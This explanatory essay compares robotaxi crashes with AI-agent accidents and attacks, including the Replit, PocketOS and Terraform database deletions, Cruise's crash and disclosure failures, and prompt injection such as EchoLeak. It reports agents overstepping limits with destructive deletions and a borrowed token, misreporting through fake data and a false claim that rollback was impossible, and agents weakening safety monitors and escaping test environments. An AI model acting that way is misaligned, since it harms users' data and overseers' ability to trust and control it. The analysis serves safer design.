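If a harmful command gets past both the person and the automated check, a company can still try to undo it, which isn't possible with a car crash. After three database deletions, one in 2025 and two in 2026, all three owners got their data back, but only one could have known beforehand that recovery was possible.

### Jason Lemkin's database

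Replit sells a browser-based service in which an AI agent builds apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts and posted about it daily. By July 17, his eighth day, he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

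The project's standing instructions read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, by SaaStr's count. The agent still ran a command that can alter a database's structure, and records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared.

The order of events is less certain than most retellings suggest. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes the agent's messages. In one, the agent reported that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. In another, it wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing the empty database and run the command, which it thought was safe because the database tool had detected no changes. If the database was already empty, that command didn't empty it. These confessions are weak evidence, because a language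 model asked to explain itself may produce a plausible but false story. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his full instructions, and that "production", the industry's word for a live system, was a grand term for such a new project.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Neither account mentions any records that stayed lost.

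Replit (2025) had announced its "time travel" feature only two months earlier. Its database supplier, Neon, explained that each checkpoint saved both code and data, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described the database rollback. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

The false answer could have made the accident much worse, because Lemkin might have started again from nothing while a good copy was available. In the earlier formula, the remaining harm *c* depends on whether people know they can repair the damage, as well as on whether they can. After an accident, the hosting company's documentation or staff are a better source on whether the damage can be repaired than the agent that caused it. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a statement.

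### What Replit changed

Masad announced new protections within days. The main one was to separate the database used for building an app from the one its customers use. Lemkin hadn't realised that his test and live versions shared a database.

Replit says the agent can no longer modify the live database directly, and for most apps it can read the live data only through a read-only copy. This is much stronger protection than a warning in capital letters, because it works even if the model ignores its instructions. But the agent can still affect live data indirectly, because any changes it made to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the column's contents are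 lost. The last protection is again a person reading a prompt, a task that Anthropic's testers did badly.

Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Lemkin had written on July 20 that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such services, and he reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he wrote this. SaaStr called the new mode a partial answer because it wouldn't truly enforce a freeze once the agent resumed coding.

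### PocketOS loses its backups

The startup PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its live database was deleted on Friday, April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how it happened.

A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the Railway account. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the live database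 was gone. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

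More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything else. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reported that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable", which suggests Railway hadn't erased them after all.

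Crane had little reason to expect this. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that deletions requested by programs were immediate and permanent. Only deletions made through Railway's website had a 48-hour recovery window. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to deletions requested by programs and also delayed the deletion of backups.

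Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains the change this way: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." That is only part of the explanation, because an ordinary script with the wrong volume number would have deleted the database just as fast. Railway's system didn't require confirmation from either people's programs or agents. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

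### The time before an action and the time it takes

Cursor's agent could have asked Crane about the credentials and waited all weekend for an answer. But the deletion took seconds, and many commands do their damage in under a second. Lemkin typed "No" and "Stop" when he saw what the Replit agent had done, and the agent replied that it was already too late. Even drivers already at the wheel typically need a few seconds to take over, so nobody reading an agent's log can interrupt a command that finishes in half a second.

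A person therefore has to prevent that kind of action or repair it afterwards. Interrupting works better when an action consists of many small steps. If an agent sends a mistaken email to 6,000 customers at ten per second, the job takes ten minutes, and stopping it after one minute spares 5,400 of them. A company can create such a delay by limiting how fast an agent may send, pay or delete. Fast trading software without adequate limits can lose large sums before anyone stops it.

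A self-driving car has much less time to decide than a software agent, but it can usually reduce the harm until the last moment. Slowing from 40 to 20 mph before an impact removes three quarters of the car's kinetic energy. An agent has no similar way to limit the damage from a single deletion request, but somebody may be able to restore the data later, whereas nobody can undo an injury.

### How undo works and where it stops

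Programmers keep their code under version control, which stores every version they save, so they can restore yesterday's code in seconds. Version control covers only the files that somebody has put under it, and it can't undo a leak. If an agent publishes a file that contains a password and a stranger copies it, removing the file doesn't help. The company has to replace the password, as Replit tells its users to do when they expose the login details of a live database, and leaked Social Security numbers are far harder to replace.

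A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. To move $100 between two accounts, a program subtracts it from one, adds it to the other, and then commits the transaction. If something fails before the commit, the database discards both changes. It can't undo them this way after the commit, and it can't undo actions outside the database, such as an email sent halfway through. Transactions also don't help if an agent deletes the whole storage volume, as PocketOS's agent did.

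Delayed deletion hides data immediately but erases it later. Railway waits 48 hours and Replit waits seven days after a user removes a live database. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, and an office that is closed at weekends would find out on Monday. In the earlier example, a deletion cost $50,000 without a backup and $500 with one. If there is a 95% chance that somebody notices within the window, the average cost is

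0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,975

About 84% of that comes from the one case in 20 in which nobody notices.

A related method is to hold an agent's changes for review before they take effect. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a user reported that Railway's own agent had erased a live database. Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had never happened, because the screenshots showed it as "Discarded".

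Backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them too. Railway's *Backups* still lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the known limitations, although Railway now delays that deletion. It is safer to keep another copy with a different provider, under a login the agent never has access to. Restoring even a good backup loses the work done since it was made. With nightly backups, that is half a day's work on average and a full day's at worst.

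For messages, the closest equivalent is delayed sending. A mail system can hold each email for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it, but the delay only helps if somebody checks in that time. Once the email arrives, the sender can only make up for it with a second action, such as a correction. Engineers call this a compensating action, and it rarely restores the original situation completely. A refund, for example, returns the money from a mistaken charge, but the customer may still owe the bank an overdraft fee. After a correction, employees still remember the salaries they saw in the first email.

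The hardest errors to undo are often ordinary ones that people discover late. Suppose an agent enters the wrong tax rate on Monday, and somebody notices on Friday, after the company has issued 300 invoices. Restoring Monday's database would remove the wrong rate, but also the week's orders. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* warns that a rollback removes all later changes, and advises users to consider its effect on outside systems. The company would probably keep the database and correct the invoices one at a time, including those that customers have already paid. PocketOS had a similar problem when it restored its three-month-old backup, because its payment provider's records were still current.

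### What the 0.8% figure means

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic roughly estimated how often agents do something irreversible. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

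Anthropic's model Claude made all of these classifications from the context of each call. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude often overestimated how much people were involved, so Anthropic treats the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight. Some of the calls probably came from tests in which nothing real was at stake.

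The PocketOS case shows how hard such a judgment is. A deletion made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the same deletion was supposedly permanent when a program requested it. Railway then recovered the data from copies the customer didn't know about. A model given only the request couldn't have determined any of this. It would also have had no reason to flag the agent's earlier step of opening the file where it found the token, since reading a file changes nothing.

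A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task with 100 actions included at least one would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

But the actions aren't independent, because what an agent does depends on its job. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that edits code in a test copy may make thousands of changes without doing anything permanent. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering. If, for example, 0.1% of actions in that half were irreversible and 1.5% in the other half, the overall rate would still be 0.8%. A software task with 100 actions would then have about a 10% chance of including an irreversible one, and any other task of that length about a 78% chance, assuming actions are independent within each half.

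Irreversible actions also cluster within tasks. In 100 tasks of 100 actions each, a rate of 0.8% means 80 irreversible actions. All 80 could come from four tasks that each send 20 emails, or they could be spread across 80 tasks with one in each. Anthropic couldn't link calls into sessions, so its data can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

The 0.8% figure is more useful for deciding when an agent should ask for approval than as a rate of harm, since most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in 125 actions, few enough for a person to read each request properly. But it is difficult for an agent to recognise which actions are irreversible. Cursor's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation may be no more reliable than the Replit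 agent's, but if it is right, the agent would have needed more information about Railway's system to ask the right question.

### Stopping halfway

A car in difficulty can usually slow down or stop, although the San Francisco blackout showed that a stopped car can hold up an ambulance. An agent can safely stop while it is reading, drafting or working in a copy. Stopping is riskier when only part of a change has taken effect. If an agent changes a database's password and stops before giving the new one to the website, the website can't reach its data until somebody finishes the job. If it is converting 10,000 prices from dollars to euros and stops after 6,000, the list contains both currencies, and starting over would convert the first 6,000 twice.

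*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by alexeyondata, describes the other deletion of 2026 from the owner's side. An interrupted change led to it. On February 26, the developer of an online course platform was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers according to a record of what already exists. The record was on the developer's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to build them again. The developer saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the operation.

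Cancelling was sensible, but it left a partial set of duplicates next to the real servers. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, the developer gave it the files from the old computer to use for comparison. The agent instead replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and then had Terraform destroy everything in that record. The developer saw the agent announce the destruction and let it continue, because removing the duplicates with the program that had created them sounded logical.

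The deletion removed the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. Support staff at Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that the developer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the snapshot held 1,943,200 rows.

In all three cases, the agent was trying to fix something else. By its own account, Replit's agent was reacting to a database that looked empty. Cursor's agent was fixing mismatched credentials, and Claude Code was cleaning up duplicates. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Three well-publicised accidents can't show how common this is, but they suggest giving agents less freedom to delete things once a task has gone wrong.

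Developers can also design changes so that stopping partway does less harm. An agent can write the 10,000 prices in euros to a new list and switch the shop over only when the list is complete. It can log each finished step so that it can resume from there, and attach a unique number to each payment so that a second attempt doesn't charge the customer again. Where none of this is possible, a stop button should let the agent finish or reverse the current step before it halts.

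After the accident, alexeyondata set up backups that Terraform doesn't control and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it, so the developer should discover a broken backup before needing it.

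## The Cruise crash, OpenAI's research agents and the reliability each use needs

A company can use a less reliable agent if it has a good backup, because the backup limits the damage from the agent's worst mistakes. Robotaxi companies have no such protection against injuries, so their cars must almost never cause a serious one. Research agents at AI companies fail at many tasks, but people there still use them every day.

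### The crash of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary, the car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the two collided. But it misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map data kept it from recognising this.

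Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the manoeuvre was meant to make the situation safer. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but it is very dangerous when someone is under the car. The software didn't detect the woman there, although a camera showed part of her legs. Like the construction worker holding a stop sign, this was a rare combination of familiar things.

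Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable. Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several possible ways to avoid it, but that its software couldn't recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit someone. A careful human driver might have slowed down on seeing a person in front of the Nissan.

Either way, Cruise could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a remote assistant's confirmation before it moves. Cruise's assistants apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately, so someone was available to check. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while, but that is a minor problem after a collision with a pedestrian.

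### What Cruise told the regulators

The assistants' knowledge didn't reach Cruise's crisis team, which had to work out early the next morning what had happened. By then Cruise had issued a press statement blaming the Nissan's driver. It didn't correct the statement when it learned more, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company showed journalists an incomplete video.

On October 3, Cruise met officials from the San Francisco mayor's office, the California DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

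The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of this omission, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permission to operate, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide, including tests with safety drivers. Its chief executive and at least ten other people left.

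Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report didn't cover GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent also looks weaker now, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation of the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

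### How one crash can end a driving programme

In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, but the suspension after the crash had also kept Cruise from carrying passengers while Waymo expanded. Similarly, Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

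Cruise's cars shared their software, so any of them might have made the same mistake in the same situation. They also shared a permit, so the DMV could stop the whole driverless fleet with one order. A taxi company, by contrast, can dismiss a dangerous driver and keep the others working. After the fares stopped, GM had to decide how long to keep paying Cruise's engineers.

A larger fleet is also more likely to have such a crash. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so an event that happens once in 100 million miles would happen to them about twice a year. A small test fleet could easily drive for years without one. As a company expands, it therefore has to make disasters rarer per mile to keep their yearly number the same.

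After a crash, a company can also limit the harm to its own business. Prompt disclosure might have let Cruise keep its permits, or at least shortened the suspension, though it wouldn't have helped the injured woman. Waymo recalled its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, and it continued to operate. The cases aren't equivalent, since no Waymo car dragged anyone under it, but Waymo's suggests that regulators don't shut down a fleet over every dangerous error.

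### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

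The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and chance can't explain a gap that large, even with so few Waymo crashes. If crashes happen independently, Waymo's true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This corrects much of the problem with national averages.

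NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust for underreporting in the other two rows.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would compare better with Waymo than the table suggests. Waymo also couldn't adjust the comparison for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also noted the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads.

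Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles. Its total is still just below the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need. The figures also leave out harm without a collision, such as the 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout.

### How often research agents succeed

Waymo has about one serious-injury crash every 90 million miles. OpenAI's researchers work with agents that fail far more often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

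The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March isn't a pure measure of ability. They may have learned which tasks suit the agents, which would raise the success rate, or started giving them harder ones, which would lower it.

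Google DeepMind's agents also work mostly alongside people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The technology site Decrypt reported that about 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In some of those cases the person may have only corrected one line or chosen between two good designs, so 88% isn't the agents' failure rate. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is the share of whole tasks that the agents completed alone.

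Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. The agents succeed unaided on fewer than half of the researchers' medium-sized tasks, so the researchers would probably not value them this much unless failures usually did little harm or the failed attempts were useful too.

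### When an unreliable agent is worth using

Whether an agent is worth using depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the share of tasks it gets right
- *V*, the value of a right result
- *c*, the cost of checking each result
- *m*, the share of wrong results that the check misses
- *L*, the loss from each wrong result that gets through

The agent produces a right result with probability *p*, which on average is worth *pV* per task. Somebody has to check every result, so the company always pays *c*. The agent is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If the check catches the error, the company throws the result away and loses only the cost of checking. If the check misses it, the company loses *L*. The average gain per task is therefore

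gain = *pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*mL*

Here *L* is the severity of a failure, written as *c* in the earlier formula for expected loss, and *m* corresponds to that formula's *u*, the chance that nobody stops an error.

Suppose a right result is worth $200, checking costs $30, and the reviewer misses 5% of wrong results. A missed error costs $500, perhaps because somebody has to repeat an experiment. At OpenAI's October rate of 46%, the gain is

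0.46 × $200 − $30 − 0.54 × 0.05 × $500 = $48.50

The dollar amounts are invented, but they show how a moderate improvement can make an agent worth using. With the same values, an agent would lose $3.25 per task at March's 23% rate. It would earn $1.25 at the 25% rate for model-serving code and about $123 at the 79% rate for monitoring. Real values would differ between these kinds of work, and *L* is probably higher for model-serving code because its errors can reach users.

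Setting the gain to zero gives the success rate at which the agent breaks even:

*p* = (*c* + *mL*) / (*V* + *mL*)

With the other values unchanged, the required rate rises quickly as a missed error becomes more expensive.

| Loss from a missed error | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $500 | 24% |
| $10,000 | 76% |
| $100,000 | 96.7% |
| $1 million | 99.7% |
| $10 million | 99.97% |

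Once the loss from a failure is large, each tenfold increase in that loss requires about one more nine of reliability. Karpathy's march of nines is therefore much longer for some jobs than for others. An agent that summarises experiments may need none of those nines, while one that can cause a million-dollar loss needs more than two.

Better checking can reduce the reliability an agent needs. If the loss is $1 million but the check misses only one error in 2,000, the required success rate falls from 99.7% to 76%, and an agent as reliable as OpenAI's monitoring agents would be worth using. A check that strict would probably cost more than $30, though a good automated test can be both cheap and strict.

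The 5% miss rate is the most doubtful number in the example. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed about 61% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. Those defects were meant to be hard to find, so the share for all errors should be lower. But if reviewers did miss 61%, the agent would need a 66% success rate to break even, even with a loss of only $500. At a 46% success rate, using the agent would lose about $100 per task.

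*c* should also include the agent's computing cost. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. If that covered 20 tasks, each would cost $120 before anybody checked it. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time would then break even only if a correct result were worth at least $355. That is plausible for two to four hours of an AI researcher's work, and OpenAI's actual costs are presumably below its list prices.

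For a driverless car, *m* is close to 1, because nobody checks a turn before the car makes it. Suppose a trip earns $5 and a serious crash costs $10 million. The company breaks even if such a crash happens once in two million trips. If a crash ends a programme worth $10 billion, the company breaks even at one crash in two billion trips. That is ten billion miles at five miles a trip, about 37 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. No company could demonstrate that reliability in advance, so a robotaxi company also has to make sure that a single crash doesn't end its programme.

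The rule has a weakness because it uses averages, and a bet with a positive average gain can still bankrupt a company that can't survive one bad result. Suppose one missed error in 10,000 costs $1 million and the rest cost $500. The average loss rises to about $600, and OpenAI's 46% would still yield an average gain of almost $46 per task. A large company could accept that risk, but a startup with $300,000 in the bank might reasonably refuse.

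### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software errors are rarely fatal, as people who expect agents to spread faster than cars often point out. But they can ruin a company, even when the software uses no AI. On August 1, 2012, a software error ruined Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, by losing it some $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later described how this happened. Knight was installing new trading code on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight had since abandoned. When the market opened, that switch started the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer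 orders.

Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function there too. Like the agents that deleted databases, they did some of the damage while trying to fix something else. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the company hadn't designed them as alarms.

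Knight lost about $170,000 a second. It needed $400 million from outside investors within days and merged with a competitor the next year. The error injured nobody, but it ended Knight as an independent company. An agent with Knight's market access could make a similar mistake and could also try to fix it itself.

With a loss of $460 million and the other values unchanged, the break-even rule would allow only about one wrong result in 135,000. But if an independent program had stopped all trading after a loss of $1 million, the required reliability would have fallen back to about 99.7%. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls of this kind. A spending limit is far easier to build than an agent that is wrong only once in 135,000 tasks, and it works regardless of why the software failed.

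Knight's loss is famous because it was so extreme, so it can't show how often such losses happen. It supports Karpathy's worst-case argument, but Patel's point about ordinary failures still holds, because few programs can spend hundreds of millions of dollars without anyone's approval.

### Physical harm from software agents

Well-documented injuries caused by software agents in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. People lost work and money when agents deleted databases in those years, but none of the owners reported an injury. Plaintiffs have blamed chatbots for several suicides, but those cases concern conversations with vulnerable people, not actions an agent took through tools.

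The lack of known cases of harm is weak evidence that agents are harmless. Companies must report robotaxi injuries to NHTSA, and a crash has a time, a place and usually witnesses. If an agent cancels the wrong medical appointment and the patient gets worse a month later, the patient may never learn that software was involved. Agents are also new to hospitals, power grids and other places where their mistakes could hurt someone, so their record comes mostly from safer work.

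Failures of ordinary computer systems can contribute to deaths. In June 2024, criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one factor in a patient's unexpected death. An agent that accidentally deleted a laboratory's records could cause a similar delay. A backup would help only if the laboratory could restore it before a patient needed the result.

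Research agents can also do more damage than wasting an afternoon of work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reported. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, its agents had escaped their testing environments. The number of incidents doesn't measure the harm they did, but a $500 estimate for *L* is clearly too low for an agent that can switch off monitoring or escape its test environment.

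The same agent can therefore be good enough for one job and far too unreliable for another at the same company. A researcher can discard its mistakes when it analyses a copy of yesterday's results. But if it can also change the monitoring software, the company needs either many more nines of reliability or a barrier that keeps the agent out of that software, and the barrier is usually much cheaper.

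## Traffic cones on robotaxis and hidden instructions to agents

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. Robotaxis and software agents also encounter people who want them to fail, and those people can do much more from a distance to an agent than to a car.

### Cones, vandals and altered road signs

In the summer of 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on them. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people setting a cone on the bonnet of an empty car, which flashed its lights and stood still until somebody removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times within a few months. Neither Cruise nor Waymo answered questions about why a cone stopped their cars. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine,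 said that developers make such software as cautious as possible because a collision would be serious. The car may then stay stopped even when it is safe to drive on.

Mission Local reported on one of the group's evenings that July. Four people met at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car at 10:40. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at the time and Cruise had about 300 at night, so the four stopped less than 1% of them. A cone would probably have stopped nearly any car in either fleet, but someone had to carry one to each car.

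Later attacks were more violent. A crowd destroyed a Waymo car in San Francisco in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). People burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Waymo withdrew its cars from the city centre (Fortune, 2025). Nobody was inside those cars, but a 2026 newspaper story listed in the AI Incident Database describes a rider trapped in a Waymo while vandals smashed it.

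These attackers have to be at the scene, where cameras and witnesses can identify them. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) describes a man accused of slashing the tyres of Waymo cars over three days while the cars' cameras recorded the attacks. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on another Waymo (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026).

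Altering a road sign is less conspicuous than putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi. Several research groups had used stickers or posters to stop image-recognition software from detecting signs, and reported an average success rate of 51.6%. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on four popular car models whose cameras read signs for the driver. Of the 30 combinations of sign, method and car tested, 28 had no effect and two worked every time.

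The success rate is probably low partly because once the cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they pass it. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. If it has an independent 90% chance of doing so at each of ten such moments, it has only about a 35% chance of hiding the sign at all ten. The tested systems assist human drivers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to robotaxis, whose maps may already show where the stop signs are. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign can leave before the cars arrive, but the sticker affects only cars on that street, and anyone who notices it can take it down.

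### How hidden instructions reach an agent

Karpathy asked Patel what the equivalent of a cone would be for an agent, and the best answer so far is prompt injection. An attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that searches its user's inbox and finds an email with instructions to forward other messages to a stranger.

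This can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one long sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part comes from, and developers train models to take orders only from the right parts, but a model can still get this learned distinction wrong. Databases had a similar problem, and programmers solved most of it by sending the command separately from the data. If a customer types a command into the name field, a well-built database stores it as a name instead of running it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that natural language is too flexible for such strict checks.

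A hidden instruction can make an agent do something harmful with whatever tools it has, while a traffic cone on a robotaxi only makes the car stop. Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do when it can't interpret its surroundings.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot could read a user's emails and any files the user had access to. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could put hidden instructions in an email to an employee. If Copilot later read that email while answering a question from the employee, it could leak confidential information to the sender. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen little sign of a theft. Microsoft had built filters against such attacks, but the researchers got past them.

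Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SecurityWeek reported in June, when the flaw became public, that Microsoft had rated it critical but fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw.

More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. If a criminal had found the flaw first, they could have written to employees at many of those businesses in one afternoon, from another country. Underhill (2026) has since reported, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to use the method against agents.

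### How an attacker changes the failure rate

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, and one odd page layout makes it send the money to the wrong account. If that layout turns up by chance once in 100,000 invoices, a company that receives 10,000 invoices a year can expect the mistake about once in ten years. Now suppose a fraudster discovers the layout and sends the company ten such invoices in one week. The company normally receives about 190 invoices a week, so the agent gets about one in 20 wrong that week, even though its software hasn't changed.

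The company could have measured the original rate very precisely and still had no warning. A failure rate from ordinary use depends on how often a difficult situation arises and how badly the agent handles it, and the attacker controls how often the situation arises.

An attacker who doesn't yet know of a weakness can search for one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

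1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

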